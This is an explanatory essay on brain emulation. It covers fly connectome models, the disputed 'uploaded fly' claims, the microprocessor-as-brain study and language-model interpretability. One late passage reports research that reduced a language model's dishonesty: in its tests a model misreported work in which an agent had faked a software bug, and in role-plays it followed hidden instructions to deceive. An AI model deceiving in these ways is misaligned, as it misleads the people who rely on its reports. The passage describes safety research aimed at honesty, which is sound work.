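These results depend on the actual wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the correct connectome.

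In a larger test, they used light to activate each of 106 cell types in the feeding region of living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis.

| Model's prediction | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| No extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was correct for about 95 percent of these types, but predicting "no extension" every time would have been correct for about 87 percent, because most cell types do nothing to the proboscis. The model is useful for narrowing the search. It reduced 106 candidates to 11, of which 10 worked in flies, but it missed 4 of the 14 that worked. If useful types were as rare as 10 in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, only about four in ten of its picks would work. That estimate is rough because it relies on a single false alarm.

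Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 percent agreed with experiment. Without the screen of 106 types, the figure falls to 84 percent, which is a better guide to the model's accuracy on harder questions. Most of the predictions were yes-or-no, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate.

Some of the predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that a class of taste neurons named after the receptor Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, but only bitter-sensing neurons could override a strong taste of sugar. The team found the same pattern in living flies. Activating either class reduced the response to weak sugar, but only activating the bitter-sensing neurons abolished the response to strong sugar. The model also predicted that flies need six particular neurons to extend the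 proboscis to water, and silencing five of these in flies had the expected effect.

The model's wrong predictions are just as instructive. A cell type called Phantom triggers proboscis extension in real flies but not in the model. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting that second neuron has no effect. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. The team suspected that Usnea acts through neuropeptides. When they suppressed a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea cells alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The team could trace both errors to something they had left out of the model, but they found the errors only by comparing it with living flies.

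### A visual system trained to see motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. Instead of treating all neurons as alike, they let the cell types differ and used a task to work out how. They took the connections between neurons and the number of synapses in each from the connectome, and used gene expression data to determine which connections excite and which inhibit. This left 734 unknown numbers: a response time and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each kind of connection. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million.

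To find the 734 numbers, the team showed the model clips from the animated film *Sintel* and used deep learning to adjust it until a small second network could work out from the model's activity how each part of the picture was moving. They used no recordings of fly neurons in this training. They trained 50 versions, which ended up with different parameters, and compared the ten that did the task best with the results of 26 earlier studies.

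Some neurons in these pathways respond mainly to brightening and others to darkening. The models' median prediction of this preference was right for all 32 cell types where it was known, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's known motion detectors, are sensitive to direction and that the cells that send them input are not. They were wrong about at least one cell type, Tm4, whose simulated voltage changed in the wrong direction in response to a flash of light.

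The researchers then removed information from the model to test which parts its predictions depended on. With the full connectome but random parameters, the model still predicted neurons' preferences for light or dark, but it predicted their direction preferences badly. A trained model with only a coarse map of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly. Merging the 64 cell types into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed cells made the trained model about as bad as the one with random parameters. So for this circuit, neither the wiring nor training on the task was enough alone to predict neural activity well.

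Trained versions of the fly model did not all arrive at the right mechanism. In real flies, a subtype of T4 cell called T4c responds to upward motion. In some versions of the model, the T4c cells preferred upward motion (average task error 5.297), in some they preferred downward motion (5.316), and in others they had no preference (5.357). Versions with the direction reversed therefore had an average error less than half a percent higher than the correct ones. Versions that performed better did tend to have more realistic neurons (the correlation was 0.60), but good performance by itself is weak evidence that a model works as the brain does.

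One measurement from a living fly can show which versions of the model are wrong. If researchers discard every version in which T4c prefers the wrong direction, the remaining versions also correctly predict the responses of two of the cells that feed it, Mi4 and Mi9. Experimenters can use a model this way to find the recording that would rule out the most versions.

The method might not work as well on denser circuits. Lappalainen and colleagues tested it on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, whose true activity they knew. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when each network had 10 percent of its possible connections, but 0.38 when it had 80 percent. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density, so a scan that revealed strengths as well as connections would help a great deal.

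Researchers can also use data from experiments on living animals to train a model from the start. Cowley and colleagues filmed 459 pairs of courting flies after silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in the male. They trained a network to predict the male's movements and song from what he saw, setting the matching unit to zero when they used data from a male with a silenced type. They trained the network only on behaviour, but its units' activity had a correlation of 35 percent with the responses of real neurons. This correlation is modest, but it shows that a model can learn something about individual cell types from how behaviour changes when they are silenced.

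### Flies with simulated bodies

In early March 2026, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly. According to Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, the company's chief executive then appeared to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a body in a physics simulator. Eon Systems says on its website that the fly walks, grooms and feeds with "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning."

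The company's own technical description makes the last part hard to accept. In it, Eon Systems says it feeds the output of the visual model described above, which Lappalainen and colleagues made with deep learning, into the brain model of Shiu and colleagues, and connects this to NeuroMechFly, an existing model of a fly's body with 87 joints. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* adds that Eon joined the pieces with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Eon's website also presents 91 percent as the model's match to a fly's neural responses. That figure comes from the 164 predictions about taste and grooming circuits, many of which concerned behaviour. None of them tested whether the brain model can control a body.

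Other critics focused on the missing anatomy and evidence. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain controlled the legs when the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who says he advised Eon privately, as having warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

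Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington answered with an experiment in *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 preprint, connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to the body of a fly. They kept the worm network fixed and used reinforcement learning to train other networks that carried signals between it and the body. The fly walked, so convincing walking is no evidence that the brain model is right, because the trained networks can account for most of the walking. Vaxenburg and colleagues had already trained an ordinary artificial network, with no fly wiring in it, to make a virtual fly walk and fly much like a real one.

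The preprint's three reviewers at the journal *eLife* agreed with its warning but found gaps in the demonstration. Brunton's group hadn't tried random or shuffled wiring in place of the worm's, a test that would have shown whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. Two reviewers also pointed out that a worm crawls rhythmically, so its network may have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. One of them expected the trick to be harder for behaviours such as visual navigation.

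Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now head of engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly was not a full copy, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He also co-wrote the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so that report's favourable account of his fly model is not independent. Srinivas Turaga, a senior member of the team behind the visual model, said that without published details nobody could tell whether Eon's fly was more accurate than a random network.

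*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's connectome directly into the network that controls a simulated body. Two tests are informative for any controller of this kind. One compares it with a version whose wiring has been shuffled, and the other removes neurons from it and compares its behavior with that of living flies that lack the same neurons. The feeding model has passed both kinds of test, so it is better evidence than any of the walking-fly models.

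### From fish to mice

The methods used on flies have begun to work in a vertebrate, but only on a small part of its brain. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the brainstem of one larval zebrafish and used this wiring to build a very simple model of how the fish holds its eyes in position. Although the wiring came from a single fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

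Models trained on recordings have been harder to transfer between individuals. Immer and colleagues trained a network on nearly an hour and a half of activity from across one zebrafish's brain to forecast its next activity. Training the network first on two other fish did not improve the forecasts. This was a single attempt at a new problem, so it doesn't rule out later success.

In mice, researchers can record from about a million neurons of the cortex at once, but they have a detailed wiring diagram for very little of the brain. The largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. According to estimates in the McGovern Institute article, a map of the whole mouse brain is another 10 to 15 years away. Schons thinks robust recording of a whole mouse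 brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever.

Rodent models rely on assumed connections. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues simulated about 52,000 neurons of the mouse's visual cortex. They inferred the connections from several sets of physiological data, then adjusted them until the model's firing resembled recordings from living mice. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, published models of parts of the rat brain, one of them with 4.2 million neurons, less than a tenth of the neurons in a rat brain. No rodent brain model has yet controlled a simulated body.

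An experimenter can silence a type of cell in such a model and learn what that type might do in a typical piece of cortex. But a simulated neuron doesn't correspond to a particular neuron in any mouse, so nobody can repeat the test on a matching real neuron, as Shiu and colleagues did in flies. Adding neurons would not fix this, so a rodent model with millions of neurons and guessed connections can be less useful for finding out what a given cell does than a fly model with 127,400 neurons and measured connections.

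### Finding neurons, predicting responses and explaining circuits

The fly models have been most useful for finding the neurons that matter to a behaviour. The best evidence comes from grooming, because Shiu and colleagues had tuned their model on feeding. In the model, they activated touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna and looked for cells that could drive aDN1, a neuron that makes a fly groom its antennae. Only four other neurons in the whole brain could do so, two of them weakly. Silencing made a difference for only three. Together, these searches found at least one neuron of every cell type that earlier experiments had linked to this circuit.

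Predicting how neurons respond is a harder test, and the successes are narrower. The feeding model reliably predicts whether a neuron will respond, but not how strongly. The visual model predicts which stimuli a cell responds to most strongly, in a circuit that researchers have studied for decades. Neither could yet predict what a fly's whole brain will do over the next minute. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* explores how to get closer to such predictions by measuring neurons' effects on one another. Only about 0.01 percent of pairs of fly neurons are directly connected, so if unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, experimenters can skip almost all pairs. Research on the worm shows how that assumption could fail.

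Models can also help with the further step of explaining how a circuit computes. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to aBN1, another neuron in the grooming circuit, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would excite aBN1, and recordings from living flies agreed, although synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups would. Shiu and colleagues then found three inhibitory neurons that receive signals from the second group and connect to aBN1. When they silenced those three neurons in the model, the second group excited aBN1 as well. This explains the result by identifying what prevents the response and what would restore it, though the team had not yet tested the explanation in flies.

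The visual model gives the same sort of explanation for T4, which compares fast excitation with delayed inhibition from neighbouring points in the image. Experiments had already established this, but the model added a possible role for the connections between T4 cells, which earlier research had mostly ignored. Researchers can sometimes learn as much from a wiring diagram without running a model. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, studied the wiring of six other cell types in the fly's visual system and predicted that they help it to see shapes, with each type responding to lines at a particular angle. The prediction still needed testing when he published it.

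All of these results relied on what people already knew about the functions of the circuits. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model on motion because they knew that the circuit detects motion. Shiu and colleagues knew which neurons taste sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, so they could recognize a useful change in activity. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute article that the challenge will be to do this for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do. If a human emulation took a reasoning test, billions of neurons would lie between the eye that reads the question and the hand that writes the answer, and nobody could specify those neurons' tasks in advance.

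None of the experiments described here produced an altered model that performed a task better than the original animal. This is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because the researchers were trying to match the animal and would have treated a virtual fly that fed more skilfully than a real one as an error. The closest thing to an attempt is the training of the visual model, which improved at detecting motion, but its scores compare versions of the model with each other, not with a fly. The better versions also tended to have more realistic neurons, so the fly's own settings may already be close to the best for that wiring and task. Researchers could test this by starting with a version that matches the fly, letting the connection strengths change freely, and measuring whether it gets better at detecting motion.

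## Whether complete access to a brain would bring understanding

Unlike the fly researchers, the owners of a human emulation would not know each circuit's purpose at the start. It is unclear whether complete access to the emulation would let them understand how the brain functions, and how much they would need to understand before they could improve it. The best-known pessimistic argument conflates these two questions.

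### Building a circuit and analysing one

The roboticist Hans Moravec makes this argument in an essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for the public. He compares several routes to machines as intelligent as people. He thinks researchers may be able to simulate whole animal nervous systems within decades, including their hormones and plasticity, and that this will greatly speed up neurobiology. But he doesn't expect it to be the winning route. Because of their "meager understanding," people would have few ways to modify the simulated designs. The cost of simulating in fine detail would slow them further, as would ethical objections once the simulations approached human scale.

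Moravec relies on a rule from Valentino Braitenberg, who analysed small nervous systems and designed artificial ones. The rule, which Braitenberg called "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis", is that designing a circuit to behave in a certain way is usually easier than explaining how an existing circuit produces its behaviour. For example, a cart might have two light sensors at the front and a motor on each back wheel. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, the cart turns towards a lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. This circuit is simple enough for a child to wire, but someone who saw only the cart's path might suppose that it calculates the lamp's distance and direction, because many different circuits would produce the same path.

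An emulation's owners would have access to its wiring as well as its behaviour, but that may not be enough to understand how it works. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience on the thirty or so neurons that produce rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. After decades of work with the wiring diagram, electrical recordings and computer models, researchers still couldn't fully explain how the rhythms arise. Byrnes says he hadn't checked the passage. But Sandberg and Bostrom mention the same circuit as one of the few circuits whose models weren't far simpler than the original, so in this case a detailed model seems to have come before a full explanation.

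Physiologists can nevertheless speed up the lobster's rhythm by bathing the neurons in certain modulating chemicals. They can adjust the circuit without being able to explain it, which is a problem for Moravec's inference from meagre understanding to meagre means of modification. His own preferred route is through commercial robots, which he expects to improve gradually until they match people, and he says that "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice". If trial and error can improve robots that nobody fully understands, a lack of understanding can't by itself rule out improving a simulated brain. His remaining reasons for treating robots and simulated brains differently are cost and ethics.

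### A video-game chip studied as if it were a brain

Konrad Kording, who later co-wrote the proposal for mapping and modelling the worm's nervous system, expected new molecular tools to shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it (*Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, 2011). An emulation would complete that shift. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the field's usual methods of interpretation to a computer chip to find out how well they work when the data are complete.

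They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Eric Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that people understand this chip "on every level", which isn't true of anything in biology. Another team had already dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes, and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. The team turned this map into a simulator accurate enough to run the original games.

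The simulator uses only the connections between transistors and a rule for how a transistor responds, so it is a small working example of emulation from parts alone. It is an easy case because all the transistors are of one type and none is noisy.

Jonas and Kording treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as three behaviours of one animal, and simulated ten seconds of each. The chip only started the games up, without anyone playing them. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

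They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It may then add the contents of two registers (small stores of numbers) in its arithmetic unit, save the result, and fetch the next instruction. An engineering student can explain this without mentioning transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards such an explanation.

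The first analysis used an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections. In the part of the chip that contains the registers, it found several "types" of transistor. Some of the groups were meaningful, such as one whose members hold a stored value between ticks of the clock. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the groups reflected positions in the circuit rather than kinds of component.

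Next they damaged the chip, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Each of those 186 belongs to a simple general-purpose circuit, such as an adder, which one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not. A neuroscientist with these results might wrongly conclude that some of the transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*. Testing a fourth game would probably have changed which transistors were necessary for only one.

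Neuroscientists also plot how a neuron's firing rate varies with something the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched on, and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular levels of brightness. The paper shows five of them, and none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They were probably more active at some stages of the game than at others.

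Jonas and Kording averaged transistor switching over patches of the chip and found rhythms that differed from region to region, with a spread of frequencies much like a brain's. Researchers often take such patterns in a brain as clues to the underlying biology or to how regions communicate. The chip has no biology, and its rhythms are by-products of whatever it is computing.

They then used the averaged signals to infer which regions influence which, with a method called Granger causality. It tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. The method found some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in *Donkey Kong* it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

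For the last method, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. These results were correct, but they reveal very little about how the chip runs a program.

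### What the chip experiment leaves open

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain. A neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, a brain does far more at once, and it evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers, as the 6502 was. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it is tiny, it has no noise, and the experimenters could do anything they liked to it.

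Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* identifies a more important difference between the chip and the brain. An engineer could describe the chip one module at a time and then use the wiring to assemble the modules into a hierarchy. Nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy would describe it, so a method that succeeded on the chip might still fail on a brain.

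The choice of experiments is easier to criticise. Apart from the damage test, Jonas and Kording only observed the chip or studied its wiring, and starting up a game uses many of its circuits together. They say they would have learned far more from the damage test if they could have made the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. They kept to whole games because neuroscientists can't isolate one operation in a brain either. An emulation would only partly solve this. Its owners could restore a saved state and present the same problem a thousand times, but even to add two numbers, the emulation has to read, pay attention, remember and answer.

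Their test for damage was also very coarse, since it recorded only whether a game drew its first picture. One faulty transistor can stop a chip, whereas people lose neurons all the time without noticing. An experimenter with an emulation could measure small changes in a reasoning score, which contain more information than a list of fatal faults.

Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their present methods. Besides experiments that isolate one computation, they ask for better theories, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They also want methods of analysis that search for hierarchies or compare several processors. They recommend testing new methods on systems like the chip, where researchers can check the answers, before trusting them on brains. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research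 on how single cells regulate their genes, compares that field's situation to Jonas and Kording's. It recommends combining large-scale measurement with large-scale interference, but warns that researchers may never be able to model whole regulatory networks explicitly.

### Artificial networks, where every number is open

Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison than the chip, because nobody designed their circuits. A language model is a network trained to continue text, which it divides into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. The final list determines which token comes next. Researchers can read and change every number in the model, repeat a run exactly, and easily do thousands of experiments, so they already have nearly all the access that an emulation would give. In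 2017 Jonas and Kording thought the difficulty of understanding such networks was a bad sign for neuroscience, if brains learn in a similar way.

Researchers have made progress since then. One obstacle was that a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a second network to imitate the first one's neurons. The second network uses up to 30 million "features", of which only about a hundred are active at any token. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name.

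Ameisen and colleagues use the features to trace how a model arrives at one answer. In one example, the model is given the "N" that begins the abbreviation of "The National Digital Analytics Group" and correctly adds "DAG". The researchers found three main paths, each running from one of the remaining words, through a feature for that word's first letter, to a feature for writing "DAG". When they test such an account by strengthening or weakening a feature inside the original model, the rest of the model usually changes as predicted, at least roughly.

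A large part of the computation remains unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in a small 18-layer model with their features, its most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts where the right token was too obvious or where the original model got it wrong, so the score on ordinary text would probably be higher. For a single prompt, they can make the match exact by adding back the errors, but this doesn't guarantee that the substitute works the same way as the original. The method also shows what information the model moves from one word to another, but not why. When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, they got a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

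Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something more general. They wanted to know which of a model's internal states it could put into words, and whether it also reasons with them. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at that layer for token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts, so J_ℓ describes what a state generally makes the model likely to output, rather than its effect in one text. Multiplying the current list by J_ℓ, and then by the table the model uses to choose its output, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens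 are usually readable. While a model computes how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, "spider" appears among them, though neither the question nor the answer contains the word.

They then changed these states to see whether the model was using them. When they replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 54 percent of trials with the smallest model and 70 percent with the two larger ones. In another test, swapping one country for another changed the answers about such facts as its capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76. It failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present.

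Finally, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest of these word-like components at every token, across a band of middle layers. In the strongest version of this test, the model's accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. It could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before, and it still produced fluent text, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The team had found a small part of the model's activity that multi-step reasoning depends on but many other abilities don't.

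That part of the activity never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers. This share doesn't measure how much of the model researchers understand, since a small signal can control a great deal and they may understand that signal badly. Gurnee and colleagues say that some of the readouts make no sense to them. They don't know what causes a concept to enter this part, and they can't predict which new tasks will depend on it. The model can also write fluent, grammatical text without it, so the method doesn't explain how the model does this.

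Applying the method to an emulated brain would raise two extra problems. First, the calculation uses derivatives, but a neuron that either fires or stays silent has no derivative at its threshold, so researchers would need approximations. Second, the method identifies internal states by their effects on a vocabulary, but a brain's outputs are signals to muscles. Tracing an internal state through to the words a person might say is much harder than looking up a token. Progress with language models shows that complete access can produce understanding, but that progress has been slow and partial even though language models are unusually easy to study.

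### How much understanding an improvement needs

"Understanding" can mean several kinds of knowledge. A theory explains how the parts of a system produce its abilities, so it can predict the effects of untried changes. A map shows only which parts affect which abilities. Someone who knows of a dial may know even less, only that changing one parameter in one direction helps, but not why.

Engineers have a theory of the 6502, but the damage test gave Jonas and Kording a poor map of it. Two of their six patterns followed the chip's clock, which sets its speed. This result didn't help explain the chip, but someone who wanted a faster chip would need it. A 6502 carries out more instructions per second if its clock runs faster, until signals no longer have time to settle, and a person can try this without knowing what an adder is. Changing the clock speed could still do damage. Atari games time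 their drawing to the television's beam, so a faster processor would probably scramble the picture.

Deliberate improvement therefore requires at least a setting to adjust and a reliable way to measure whether adjusting it helps. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder on much the same basis, without a settled account of how it works.

But somebody has to find out which parameters to adjust, and a map would help with that. Suppose an emulation has 10,000 adjustable parameters, and 10 of the adjustments would improve its reasoning. Trying them in random order would take about 900 tests on average to reach the first useful one. At the rate estimated earlier, 31 tests a year for $100 million, this would take 29 years. Chance alone would also make more than 20 useless changes look helpful at the usual 5 percent threshold. If a map narrowed the list to 100 adjustments without losing any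 of the 10, the first success would take about nine tests, or less than four months. The numbers are invented, but they show how partial knowledge could determine whether a search is affordable.

This assumes that the map shows where improvements are possible, but most maps are made by damaging parts and seeing what fails. Removing the clock signal or breaking any of the 1,560 transistors that all three games need would stop the chip, but only the clock offers a way to make it faster. Likewise, if a language model can't do multi-step reasoning without certain components, strengthening them won't necessarily improve its reasoning. Turning each parameter slightly up and slightly down, and measuring both results, would produce a more useful map than removing parts.

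Gurnee and colleagues used their partial understanding to make a model more honest, not more intelligent. They argued that if a model reasons with states it could put into words, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it acts when uninterrupted. They interrupted tasks with a question asking the model to reflect, and trained it only on answers that applied ethical principles to the situation. Then they tested it without the question. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they suppressed the ethical concepts that the training had added to its internal states, the score rose back to 0.22.

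Nobody involved had a theory of the whole model or knew which parameters to change. They understood enough to choose what to train, and the training procedure found the new values. In a second test, on role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but suppressing the added concepts raised it only to 0.23. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from a mechanism they haven't traced. The example supports the view that a map can be enough when an automatic method can adjust the parameters. The evidence is limited, because another language model did the scoring and more honest answers may be easier to produce than better reasoning.

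A theory becomes necessary when an improvement consists of many changes that are useless separately. The 6502 has no instruction for multiplying, so programs have to multiply by repeated shifting and adding. Building a multiplier into the chip would take many new transistors, all connected correctly, and the first hundred would do nothing by themselves. Adjusting existing parameters one at a time would never produce it. The same would be true of a brain if greater intelligence required a new kind of circuit, or a new learning rule together with changes to everything that depends on the old one. Moravec's pessimism is reasonable for such redesigns, but much less so for changes to parameters the brain already has, which an emulation's owners could start testing as soon as it ran.

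## Which changes to a brain might raise its intelligence

The owners of an emulation could change it in six main ways. They could add neurons, rewire the existing ones, alter how quickly synapses learn, adjust the chemicals that modulate the brain, reduce noise and fatigue, or connect the brain directly to other software. The evidence on these changes comes from natural differences between people, drug trials and laboratory animals. There is also a general argument from evolution that simple changes shouldn't help much.

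### The argument from evolution

If a simple mutation could make people far more intelligent without any drawback, it would probably have appeared long ago and spread. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) concluded that any simple, major enhancement of human intelligence must be a net evolutionary disadvantage. The name comes from a Daniel Keyes story in which surgery makes a mouse, Algernon, more intelligent, but only temporarily. The essayist Gwern, whose *‘nootropic’ directory* lists the 2010 essay "The Algernon Argument", later applied the idea to drugs that people take to think better.

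In their chapter *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the argument into a test they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to explain why people haven't already evolved to have it. They think a proposal can meet this challenge in three ways.

One way to argue that a change to the brain would help is to show that a tradeoff is different now from when the brain evolved. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, or 60 percent in newborns. Our ancestors often went hungry, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. A slightly larger or more active brain might have done them more harm than good, but it might benefit someone with plenty of food and access to a caesarean section.

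Another is to show that people want something evolution didn't select for, as with contraception. The last is to show that evolution couldn't have produced the change. Evolution may have lacked the materials or the time, or the change may have needed several mutations that are each harmful on their own.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent. By the paper's figures, the mutation takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation, to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. The paper describes the mutation as recessive, which means that a person needs two copies to benefit, but the figure fits a mutation that helps in a single copy. A recessive one would take about ten million generations, because at first almost nobody would inherit two copies. This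 correction strengthens the paper's point that evolution could easily have missed small improvements.

An emulated brain doesn't have to fit inside a skull or through a birth canal, so some changes meet the challenge immediately. Extra long-distance wiring, for example, would only take up more memory. Energy still matters somewhat, because event-driven software does more computation when the brain is more active.

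Other tradeoffs would remain in software because they come from the problems a brain has to solve. If a brain revises its beliefs quickly, flukes will mislead it more often, and if it shuts out distractions, it will miss warnings. Evolution's compromise may be about right for an emulation too. The argument is therefore weak against changes that biology avoided to save energy or space, and much stronger against changes to how the brain weighs information. People who don't know what a parameter is for often won't know which kind of limit set it.

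Yudkowsky allows exceptions to his law. Someone could give one ability more neurons at the expense of others, or design a package of changes that are harmful separately but compensate for each other. He warns that the law "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident." That is probably right for packages, for the same reason that nobody would stumble on a multiplier circuit by adjusting a chip one transistor at a time. But the warning seems too strong for single parameters in an emulation. If evolution kept a parameter low only to save energy, raising it could help even if the person who raised it didn't know why.

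### Larger brains and different wiring

To add neurons, the owners would create new entries in the emulation's database and give each one connections and synaptic strengths. The main reason to think this would help is that people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled 194 independent samples totaling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3.6 points above average. Brain size accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in scores.

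Pietschnig and colleagues also repeated the analysis with many choices of data and method. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and selective reporting had probably inflated them somewhat. Bostrom and colleagues, who use brain growth as one of their main examples of a promising enhancement, give a correlation of about 0.4, which is above that range.

The figure is also only a correlation. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, note that men's and women's brains differ substantially in size but their average scores differ very little or not at all, so other features of the brain must compensate. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, found genes linked to both brain volume and intelligence, which could affect each separately. Intelligence may also partly influence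 brain size. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* used genetic variants to separate cause from effect, and reported that cognitive ability influences the area of the cortex and the volume inside the skull from early childhood onwards. Even if size does raise intelligence, people with large brains grew up with their extra cells, while an adult emulation would receive them all at once.

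Brain scans offer little guidance on which connections to rewire. Deary and colleagues describe research on 73-year-olds in which measures of the cortex, the deeper regions and the white matter (the brain's long-distance wiring) together accounted for up to 18 percent of the differences in general intelligence. But in UK Biobank, a very large British health study, a similar combination accounted for 13.6 percent in older people and only 5.4 percent in middle-aged people, for whom it was no better than total brain volume alone. *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* looks at how efficiently the wiring connects different regions. Such information is closer to what an emulation's owners would want, but scans of living people show only bundles of fibres, not individual synapses.

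A simpler edit would leave the connections alone and shorten the time signals take to travel along them. This time may affect intelligence, since according to Deary and colleagues, some of the genetic variants associated with intelligence lie in genes that help to form oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres and so speed up their signals. In an emulation, each delay is a number that can be changed directly. However, many circuits depend on signals arriving together, and some synapses strengthen or weaken according to which of two neurons fired first. Cutting every delay by a tenth would upset this timing wherever the neurons themselves still ran at their old speed.

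### Hundreds of small genetic effects

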